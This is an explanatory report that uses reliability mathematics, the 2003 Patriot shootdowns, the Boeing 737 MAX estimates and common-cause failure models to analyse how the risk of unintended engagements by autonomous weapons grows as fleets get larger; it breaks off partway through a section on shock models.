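# Failure risk of deployed autonomous weapons as fleet size grows

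## What fleet failure means and how many autonomous weapons are in use

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. A fleet is all the weapons of one type, or running the same software, that are in use over the same period. Fleet failure is the risk of errors across a fleet rather than in a single weapon. Armies that rely on drones use them in large numbers, often with the same software on every one. An error that is rare when one weapon is tested, such as attacking the wrong target, can then occur every week somewhere in the fleet, or affect much of the fleet on the same day.

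### Which weapons count as autonomous

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy also known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the system or an operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though software may handle the tracking, timing and final approach.

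Two familiar kinds of drone therefore fall outside the definition. With a remotely piloted drone, a person steers and decides what to hit. A homing drone flies the last stretch by itself, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link, but its pilot chose the target vehicle beforehand.

Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is only a class. A drone sent to a stretch of road to hit any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose both the road and the model. A weapon that can pick and attack targets without further input is autonomous even if an operator can override it. The directive does not cover mines.

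These boundaries are disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what the term means. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon, as should the drone that delivers the explosive. This is sensible for assessing fleet risk, since drones of different makes can share a fault if they share targeting software. The definitions may also change. The wording above comes from the January 2023 version of the directive, and CSIS notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

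### What counts as a failure

The most important failure here is an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the human operators did not intend to attack. The Department of Defense also uses the term for collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Patriot air-defence batteries clearly made unintended engagements when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

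A weapon that crashes in an empty field, misses its target or stops has also failed, but it has attacked nobody by mistake. In August 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, a microwave weapon overloaded the circuits of 49 small drones at a test in Indiana. All 49 fell onto the grass together, so the whole group failed without a single unintended engagement. A weapon with no mechanical fault can still attack the wrong target because of a decoy, a false signal, a careless instruction or a situation its designers never thought of, all of which the directive lists among the causes of failure.

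The department also accepts some risk of unintended engagements. It aims to reduce them to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and notes that the lowest possible risk would mean never attacking anything. The directive doesn't give a number for "acceptable" or require a separate figure for the whole fleet, even though a level that looks acceptable for one weapon may not be acceptable for ten thousand.

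### Three questions about a fleet

The error rate is the chance that one weapon makes an unintended engagement in one use. Exposure is the total number of occasions on which the fleet could fail. If each use is the throw of a die and a six is an unintended engagement, the error rate is one in six. Throwing sixty dice once or six dice ten times gives an exposure of sixty.

A drone's error rate can sound much safer when it is given per vehicle inspected rather than per flight. Suppose a drone inspects forty vehicles on each flight and has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly attacking each one. Its error rate per flight is then about one in 25.

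Failures are independent if one weapon's failure does not change the chance that another fails. Rolls of ordinary dice are independent in this sense. If sixty dice were wired together so that all of them showed whatever the first one showed, each would still have one chance in six of landing on a six, but either all sixty would land on a six or none would. In a real fleet, a software fault, a bad update or a lost signal could link weapons in a similar way, and the failure of several weapons through one such shared cause is called a common-cause failure. Failure correlation measures how strongly two weapons in a fleet tend to fail together, from 0 for the ordinary dice to 1 for the wired ones.

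The fleet's risk has three measures: how many failures its owners should expect, how likely at least one failure is, and how likely a mass failure is, meaning the failure of a large part of the fleet in the same period. The table gives all three for a single throw and counts half the fleet or more as "a large part", which is an arbitrary cut-off.

| | Six ordinary dice | Sixty ordinary dice | Sixty wired dice |
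|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sixes | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one six | 67% | more than 99.99% | 17% |
| Chance that half or more are sixes | 6% | about 3 in a billion | 17% |

The answers can move in opposite directions. Going from six ordinary dice to sixty multiplies the expected number of failures by ten and makes at least one almost certain, but it makes a mass failure almost impossible. Wiring the sixty dice together doesn't change the expected number, but it makes a throw with no failures far more likely and raises the chance of a mass failure from almost zero to one in six. Someone who watched only a few throws of the wired dice would probably see no sixes and might conclude that the wired dice were safer.

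A claim that a larger fleet is "riskier" or "safer" means little unless it is clear which of the three questions the speaker has in mind. Two people can agree on the error rate and the fleet size but disagree about the danger, because one is worried about wrongful deaths adding up over time and the other about a single failure that kills many people.

A software fault can keep causing unintended engagements until someone grounds or repairs the fleet, or the fleet runs out of weapons. The time to correction runs from the start of a failure until people stop it or its effects end. During that time, a fleet that attacks more often does more damage per hour.

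### How many autonomous weapons are in use

Answering the three questions requires a fleet size, and good numbers are scarce. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons go through its review under Directive 3000.09. Most published counts cover something other than autonomous weapons in use, such as drones built, drones planned or missions flown with some AI on board. The counts are also much smaller for higher degrees of autonomy.

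The largest figures are for production. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) wrote in December 2025 that Ukraine can afford to make four million drones a year and that one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 a month. These figures cover drones of all kinds, which Davis describes as remotely piloted devices with differing degrees of autonomy. Neither figure is a count of drones in the field or of drones that choose targets. Even in Operation Spider Web, the June 2025 attack in which Ukraine sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases, the drones relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief.

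Some drones have target recognition on board. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reported in July that people still steer most small attack drones in Ukraine, by radio or through a thin fibre-optic cable, and hand over only the final leg to AI. An add-on module for that final leg costs about $500 and lets a drone that loses its connection keep chasing its target by sight.

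By the Pentagon's definition, a drone with such a kit is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The number of autonomy kits delivered would therefore measure how many drones can home in on a target, and would be at best an upper limit on how many of them choose one. The engineering difference may be small, because the same camera, processor and vehicle-recognition software can do either job. A semi-autonomous drone just has to wait for a person to choose the target. Choussat says armies mostly still require this because only people can reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. If that is right, the error rate of a fully autonomous drone in a crowded battle is for now too high for its own side to be comfortable using it, though Choussat gives no number for it.

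Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets several drones coordinate an attack. By the autumn of 2025, Ukrainian units had used it more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief. That implies at least 300 drone flights. It is less clear how autonomous these missions were. The Cipher Brief describes drones operating with people "almost entirely out of the loop", but does not say who approved each target. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told the same outlet that the components of a true swarm existed but had not yet been combined. The figure is also a year old, and equipment in this war changes by the month.

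American figures mostly describe plans and don't show how many autonomous weapons American forces have in service today. The Cipher Brief reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has paid three companies for prototype software to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed machines. It also reports that DARPA, the military research agency, has said the United States could deploy swarms of up to 1,000 armed drones by 2027. The Pentagon is organising to buy and run such fleets. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, put a single manager in charge of its unmanned systems portfolio (*Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has since set near-term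 deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Attacks in which drones chose the target

Only scattered cases of full autonomy in combat are on record. The best-known one took place near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine around 2024 and became widely known in 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* that ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two soldiers. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, calls the attack a test and adds that it destroyed a lorry. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, people chose the area and AI picked the targets inside it. He said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." By his account, the drones were autonomous under every definition above and targeted people.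 Nearly anything they hit would also have counted as intended, so the account reveals little about their error rate.

In the other case, a small winged Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this attack and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting. The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and unencrypted object-recognition software, as Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*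 that resellers offer it.

On Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station, and the software did not single out the three people who died. The drone had no link to an operator in flight, and it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The deaths seem to have resulted from a flying error. Whether they count as an unintended engagement or a fatal crash depends on how broadly one defines "unintended engagement", and anyone who compiles an error rate from incidents like this will have to settle that definition first.

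A Swedish drone has since picked a target by itself and bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). Like the others, this single strike does not show how many such drones are in service.

Calculating an error rate would require the number of unintended engagements and the number of uses, but these reports describe only a handful of incidents and give neither total. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, but this is a loss rate and covers mostly piloted drones that jamming, nets or gunfire stopped. It doesn't show how many of the drones that got through hit the wrong thing, or how many of the lost ones fell on someone. Better records may be hard to get. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies through jamming with no link to its pilot, nobody can check what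 it saw or aimed at, even after the strike.

Because the fleet size is only vaguely known and the error rate is unknown, much of the debate is about how the risk should grow as fleets do. The simplest view is that more weapons mean more failures, because even a tiny error rate adds up over enough uses. Others worry more about identical weapons failing together. A third view is that interactions between weapons create new failures that no test of a single machine would reveal. A fourth, opposed to the other three, is that failure rates can be managed as fleets grow, because engineers find faults and correct them in every weapon.

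## The view that more weapons mean more failures

The argument for expecting more failures from a larger fleet is based on arithmetic. It applies even when the weapons are well made and carefully used, and when there is no hacking, enemy deception or interaction between weapons.

### Kallenborn's multiplication

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, made this argument in *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021). Even if good design, testing and validation brought an autonomous weapon's risk of hitting a wrong target down to 0.1%, Kallenborn wrote, the risk would still be substantial when multiplied across thousands of drones. The 0.1% figure is hypothetical and probably too low, since Kallenborn expects some countries to rush and skimp on testing.

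Swarms of thousands of drones were already plausible then. The Pentagon had released 103 small unarmed drones from a fighter jet in 2016, and India had shown a swarm of 75 and wanted more than 1,000. Kallenborn calculated that 39,000 armed drones could do as much harm as the atomic bomb on Nagasaki. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) had put the deaths at Nagasaki at between 39,000 and 80,000, so Kallenborn seems to have used the lower figure and assumed one death per drone.

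Kallenborn was writing about swarms, whose members exchange information, but the same multiplication applies to drones that don't communicate with each other. It also applies to repeated use, since using a weapon more often creates more chances for an error, a point Kallenborn credits to Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI.

Armies can now use this many weapons within months. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, drones that carry their own warheads, against targets inside Russia in about three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet has an AI-enabled optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but that does not show how often a person chose the target first. As an illustration, at Kallenborn's rate of 0.1%, 10,000 flights would result in about ten unintended engagements.

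### From one weapon's error rate to a fleet's risk

Let p be the error rate and N the exposure, counted in uses. Each use adds p failures on average, so the expected number of failures is Np. For Kallenborn's error rate of 0.001 and swarm of 39,000, that is 39 failures.

The chance of at least one failure is easiest to find by way of the chance of none. One use goes right with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, two uses both go right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N uses all go right with probability (1 − p)^N. What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

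1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, and the formula shortens to 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on the product Np. A thousand uses with a failure probability of one in a thousand per use and a million uses with a probability of one in a million both give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

The table uses p = 0.001. The short formula agrees with the exact one to within 0.02 of a percentage point in every row.

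| Uses (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 39,000 | 39 | all but certain |

At the top of the table, ten times as many uses mean almost ten times the chance of at least one failure. Near the bottom, that chance is already close to 100% and can hardly rise, but the expected number of failures keeps growing. Going from 10,000 uses to 39,000 barely changes the chance of at least one failure but nearly quadruples the expected number.

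The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 0.69/p uses (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2) and 95% after about 3/p. These figures come from setting (1 − p)^N, the chance of no failure in N uses, equal to one half and one twentieth and solving for N. For a weapon that errs once in a million uses, the chance reaches 50% at about 690,000 uses and 95% at about three million.

The formula can also be used to calculate the error rate a weapon needs to keep the risk at a level an army will accept. To keep the chance of any unintended engagement below 5% over 39 uses, an error rate of one in 760 is enough, and Kallenborn's hypothetical weapon would meet that requirement. Over 39,000 uses, the required rate is one in 760,000. A weapon can therefore be reliable enough for a trial but, with the same software, have an error rate hundreds of times too high for a war.

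Missile engineers multiplied survival probabilities in this way during the Second World War. The US Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) traces the method to work on the German V-1 flying bomb and to Eric Pieruschka's theory that if one part survives with probability 1/x, then n identical parts all survive with probability (1/x)^n. Engineers sometimes call the result Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a pioneer of reliability engineering. NAVSEA's history is unreliable in places, since it puts Wernher von Braun, better known for the V-2 rocket, in charge of the V-1 team, but the mathematics is sound. A missile with 100 vital parts, each 99% reliable, works only about 37% of the time.

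The same law gives a fleet's chance of having no failures, with each use taking the place of a part. But a missile is lost when one part fails, whereas a fleet keeps fighting after a wrongful attack, and by then it may have hit thousands of the right targets. If the errors are still 0.1% of all attacks, a defender of the weapon can fairly ask why 39 errors in 39,000 attacks are worse than one in 1,000. The defender can also ask what would have been used instead. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whom Kallenborn cites, believes that autonomous weapons may one day do less harm to civilians and property than human soldiers do. If the weapons replaced something worse, a larger fleet could reduce wrongful deaths even while making more errors.

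That reply works well where harms add up. It is weaker where a single error can change the course of events, as in Kallenborn's example of a swarm that accidentally kills soldiers of a country outside the war. If one unintended engagement in 100 were of that kind, the chance of at least one over 39,000 uses would be about 32%, and the thousands of successful attacks would not offset such an error.

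### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries had this problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two friendly aircraft for reasons that dated back years.

Patriot is a radar-guided air-defence missile system. The US Army introduced it in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but from the 1991 Gulf War onward used it mainly against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned role against aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the system mistook it for a missile.

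Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot's automated engagement software misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later upgrades, and training and operating procedures did not address it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also made crews more confident. Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews trained by rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key control posts.

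The coalition sent about 60 Patriot fire units to the war, up to 40 of them American. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile engaged. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly, but conditions in this war were nearly the opposite.

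Two safeguards then failed. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that identifies them by answering an electronic challenge. The version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. The crews also knew little about the wider air battle, because Patriot, the airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share one picture of the sky. A battery's closest connection was its battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

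In the first shootdown, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and destroyed it. In the second, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and destroyed it. The two shootdowns killed three crew members. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

Human operators oversaw the software that controlled the missiles. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss and asked for the study, was troubled by their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley calls this automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine, but puts little of the blame on the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do. Over the years, designers had automated one function after another and left the remaining tasks to people without checking whether they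 could do them.

Suppose that software misclassifies one aircraft in 1,000 and an alert operator catches nine in ten of those mistakes. The combined error rate is then one in 10,000. If the operator instead accepts every recommendation, the rate stays at one in 1,000.

The Defense Science Board made the counting argument. It estimated that, with so many flights and fire units, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, and that "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents". It also called for repairs to Mode IV, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control. These measures would lower an error rate that was higher than it had to be, or keep aircraft away from the batteries.

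### One record, four error rates

Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends heavily on what one divides by. All four figures below come from the same two shootdowns.

| Divide two shootdowns by | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18%, or 1 in 5.5 |
| Patriot fire units | about 60 | 1 in 30 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible sightings of a flight by a fire unit | about 2.5 million | about 1 in 1.2 million |

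The last row is calculated as if each of the 60 units could have observed every flight once. The result is consistent with the Defense Science Board's "in the millions", but the assumption is surely too simple.

Hawley uses the 18% figure, which makes Patriot look far more dangerous than the one in 1.2 million does. The 18% is a good measure of how often batteries that fired were firing at their own side, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends on how many missiles the enemy launched. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and everything else had stayed the same, including the three deaths, the figure would have dropped to about 2%.

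The rate per flight is better for planning. On this record, a war with twice as many flights and the same number of batteries would have about four shootdowns. If the coalition also doubled the number of batteries, the possible sightings would quadruple and the expected shootdowns would rise to about eight. Exposure can thus grow faster than the fleet when both the weapons and the things they might hit by mistake increase. However, the record contains only two shootdowns, which is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000.

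### How safety engineers count across a fleet

American military programmes have a formal way to rate risks for a whole fleet. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known by its number, MIL-STD-882E, tells them to rate each hazard by severity and by probability. It describes every probability level twice, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet or inventory. In slightly shortened form, the levels are:

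| Level | Over the life of one item | Across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuous |
| Probable | Several times | Frequent |
| Occasional | Likely at some time | Several times |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect |
| Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible |

The right-hand column is always worse, which expresses the counting argument in words. But the table does not account for the size of the fleet. A hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring over an item's life would probably count as remote. The chance that it ever occurs in a fleet of ten is about 1%. In a fleet of 39,000, it should be expected 39 times, so "unlikely" is the wrong description.

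Numerical definitions of probability would help, and earlier editions of the standard relied on them more. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that the 2012 edition took them out of the mandatory text and left an example in an appendix. In the main text, "improbable" still generally means less than one in a million, but the text doesn't specify whether that is per use, per hour or per lifetime.

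The severity scale also counts a single death as "catastrophic", its highest category, so the matrix gives the same rating to a fault that might kill one person and an equally probable fault that might kill thousands.

The department has made only minor revisions to the standard since then. Change 1, issued in September 2023, added civilian harm to the risks that programmes should consider, according to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. None of the changes Hales lists alters the probability levels. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, shows Change 1 as the current version. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, but a full new edition still needed approval.

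Civil aviation regulators have quantified the same idea. They want any single technical failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation engineers usually trace this limit to past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so such faults caused about one accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible faults of this kind, and gave each an equal share of the total.

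A large fleet justifies a limit as strict as one in a billion per flight hour for each type of fault that would destroy an aircraft. If 4,800 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly a total of 14.4 million hours. One type of fault exactly at the limit would then destroy an aircraft about once in 70 years, and 100 such types would destroy one or two aircraft a year.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made an estimate of this sort for the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia after a fault in its flight-control system. That December, the agency estimated that a fleet of 4,800 would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody improved the aircraft, as Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reported.

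With 15.4 accidents among 4,800 aircraft, each aircraft has about a one in 310 chance of an accident over its service life, but the fleet has a fatal crash about every three years. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and react correctly within ten seconds. If a wrong reaction always meant a crash, 15.4 crashes would imply about 1,540 occurrences of the fault. A 99% success rate is excellent for one crew facing the fault once, but it still leaves many crashes across the fleet.

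The FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines on 7 November, as FlightGlobal reported, but let the MAX keep flying. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, later defended not grounding the aircraft at once, saying the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia five months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The agency had the fleet figure and had multiplied correctly, but it lacked a reliable idea of how much safer the directive had made each flight.

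### What the argument assumes

The result of the multiplication depends on the assumed error rate. If the true rate for Kallenborn's weapon were ten times lower than 0.1%, the swarm would make about four errors, and if it were ten times higher, 390. Official estimates can be wrong by more than a factor of ten. When regulators grounded the MAX, it had had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, compared with one per ten million for the previous 737, according to industry estimates in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. At the MAX's rate, a fleet of 4,800 making four flights a day each would have about 14 crashes a year, whereas the FAA had forecast one every three years. The comparison is rough, because two crashes are too few to establish a rate and the first came before the directive, but a gap of about fortyfold suggests that the forecast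 was much too low.

The formulas also treat the error rate as constant, which it won't be. The expected number of failures is still N times p as long as p is the average over the uses that actually take place, but that average changes when the uses change. Suppose a drone makes one error in 10,000 uses in open country and 91 in 10,000 in towns. An army that sends one drone in ten to a town has an average error rate of 0.1%. If the front moves and every drone flies over a town, the rate is about nine times as high. A similar problem arose with Patriot, when a system suited to heavy missile attacks was used under a sky full of friendly aircraft. An error rate can also fall as engineers correct faults, but it would have to halve each time exposure doubled to keep the expected number of failures level.

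The weakest assumption is that failures are independent. As with the wired dice, the expected number of failures is the same without it, but the chance of at least one failure, the rules of thumb for even and 95% odds, and any confidence that the total will be close to the average all depend on it. If failures were independent, Kallenborn's 39,000 drones would make between 27 and 51 errors about 95% of the time. A software fault shared by all the drones could instead cause no errors in 999 operations out of 1,000 and send every drone to a wrong target in the other one. The average would still be 39 errors per operation.

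## The view that identical weapons fail together

A fault that sends one drone to the wrong target is probably present in every other drone that runs the same software. People who hold this view therefore worry less about errors adding up over a long war than about much of a fleet failing on the same day. They can accept Kallenborn's multiplication, including the error rate, and still think it leaves out the more important danger.

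### Scharre's argument about combined damage

This worry is central to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Scharre starts with a single weapon and asks how much damage it could do from when it begins to fail until someone stops it. That depends on its warhead, the type of target it attacks, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. The Harpy, a drone that can search for radars for over two and a half hours before diving into one, can hit at most one wrong target. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles could hit a wrong target with each missile.

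Since identical weapons probably share any software flaw, Scharre argues that a military must also weigh the "aggregate damage potential" of all the weapons of one type in operation at the same time. A fleet of 10,000 single-use drones could carry out at most 10,000 wrongful attacks, while 10,000 drones with four missiles each could carry out 40,000. The result could be heavy civilian casualties, escalation in a crisis, or what Scharre calls mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. Even if a weapon fails less often than a human-controlled one, it could cause a catastrophe if the whole fleet failed at once.

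Soldiers make terrible mistakes too, and one mistake can kill many people. But "humans tend to be idiosyncratic", Scharre writes, and thousands of them across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake. This variation gives an army of people some protection against mass failure. It is one reason Scharre wants a person to approve each attack where possible, so that each engagement depends on a separate human decision even when every weapon runs the same software.

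The contrast between human crews and identical weapons is a matter of degree. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned from the same drills to trust the same system. Hawley described the result as a culture, and a shared culture can lead people to make the same mistake. Machines with a common flaw fail together only if they all meet the conditions that trigger it. A fault in handling dates could affect every drone at midnight, but a fault in recognising lorries under snow would affect only the drones that encountered one.

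In their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the reliability engineers Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, a common property that exposes several machines to that cause. Their coupling factors include the same software, hardware, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. Drones of one type in one offensive would share most of these. Updates can also make them fail together, and *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* lists "cascading failure from a single software update" among the dangers of relying on software in war.

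Scharre describes how bad a mass failure could be but doesn't estimate how likely one is. That takes a model.

### One cause that hits every weapon

Suppose that in any one operation there is a chance c that a shared cause makes all N weapons fail. If it does not strike, each weapon fails independently with chance q. The error rate of each weapon is then

p = c + (1 − c)q

Someone who tests one weapon at a time can at best learn p, not how much of it comes from c, which matters a great deal for the fleet. The table is for 10,000 weapons, each used once, with an error rate of 0.001 in every row.

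| Part of p that comes from the shared cause | c | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 99.995% | practically zero |
| A tenth | 0.0001 | 10 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 0.0005 | 10 | 99.3% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Nine tenths | 0.0009 | 10 | 63% | 1 in 1,100 |
| All | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The number is 0.001 raised to the power of 10,000, or a decimal point followed by 29,999 zeros and a one, which is even smaller than "practically zero" suggests.

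The expected number of failures is Np no matter how p is split between independent and shared causes. If a tenth of p comes from the shared cause, nine of the ten expected failures are independent and one comes from the shared cause. That one is an average, because the shared cause produces 10,000 failures in one operation out of 10,000 and none in the rest.

The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^N, where c is the chance that a shared cause makes every weapon fail, q is the chance that a weapon fails independently, and N is the number of weapons. With 10,000 weapons, even a small q makes some failure almost certain, so the result barely changes until the shared cause accounts for nearly all of p, each weapon's overall chance of failure. An army could therefore see about nine errors in every operation and conclude that its drones fail one at a time and at a tolerable rate,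 while still running a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing control of all of them.

That risk builds up with use. The next table covers the same fleet over 1,000 operations, assuming that the army replaces any weapons it uses up and that the chances stay the same throughout.

| Over 1,000 operations | None of p shared | A tenth shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
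| Chance of at least one total failure | practically zero | 9.5% | 63% |
| Usual number of failures if there is no total failure | about 10,000 | about 9,000 | 0 |
| Usual number if there is exactly one | – | about 19,000 | 10,000 |

The chance of at least one total failure is 1 − (1 − c)^1,000. If all of p comes from the shared cause, the army has a 37% chance of getting through ten million uses without an unintended engagement, in which case it would surely think its weapons close to perfect. It has a 26% chance of two or more total failures. A real army would presumably ground the fleet after the first, so whether more followed would depend on how well it found and repaired the fault.

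### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers studied how identical parts fail together decades before anyone built fleets of drones. A reactor has spare pumps so that one can take over when another fails. If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and failures are independent, two pumps will both fail once in a million demands, and four will all fail once in a trillion. These estimates are far too optimistic if one bad batch of parts or one badly trained maintenance crew can disable every pump.

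In 1975 K. N. Fleming introduced a simple correction, the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of one unit's failures that come from common causes. The model assumes that every common cause disables the whole group. If β is 10% and each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, two pumps both fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Four pumps also all fail about once in 10,000 demands, so the third and fourth add almost no protection.

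For weapons, this is the shared-cause model above with c = βp, so the row in which a tenth of p comes from the shared cause has a β of 10%. Engineers care mostly about all the pumps failing, because pumps back one another up, whereas each drone that attacks the wrong target does separate harm.

The beta factor is also close to the failure correlation, r. For two given weapons,

r = (chance that both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p))

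This gives 0 for the ordinary dice and 1 for the wired ones. In the shared-cause model, r = c(1 − q)/p, which is almost exactly β when q is small.

β is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, according to Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*. They put it at about 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher where units have the same environment, design or maintenance. For 10,000 drones with an error rate of 0.001, that range would put the chance of total failure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per operation.

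Engineers often get β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores are unexplained and seem somewhat arbitrary. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, gives a β ranging from 0.1% for the best marks to 30% for the worst.

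A larger problem for fleets is the model's assumption that a common cause disables every unit. In the nuclear record, common causes often left some units working. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) found the model only slightly pessimistic for groups of up to three or four units and generally too pessimistic for larger groups. A Norwegian method called PDS corrects for this with multipliers based on expert judgement. It sets the chance that every unit fails at 50% of the two-unit figure for a group of three, and at 15% for a group of six. The published multipliers stop at six units, so they don't cover a fleet of 10,000.

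### Shocks that hit part of a fleet

A jamming attack might mislead only the drones within range, and a map error only those that fly over the affected area. Shock models allow for such partial failures. In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, shocks arrive at random, and each unit exposed to a shock fails with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

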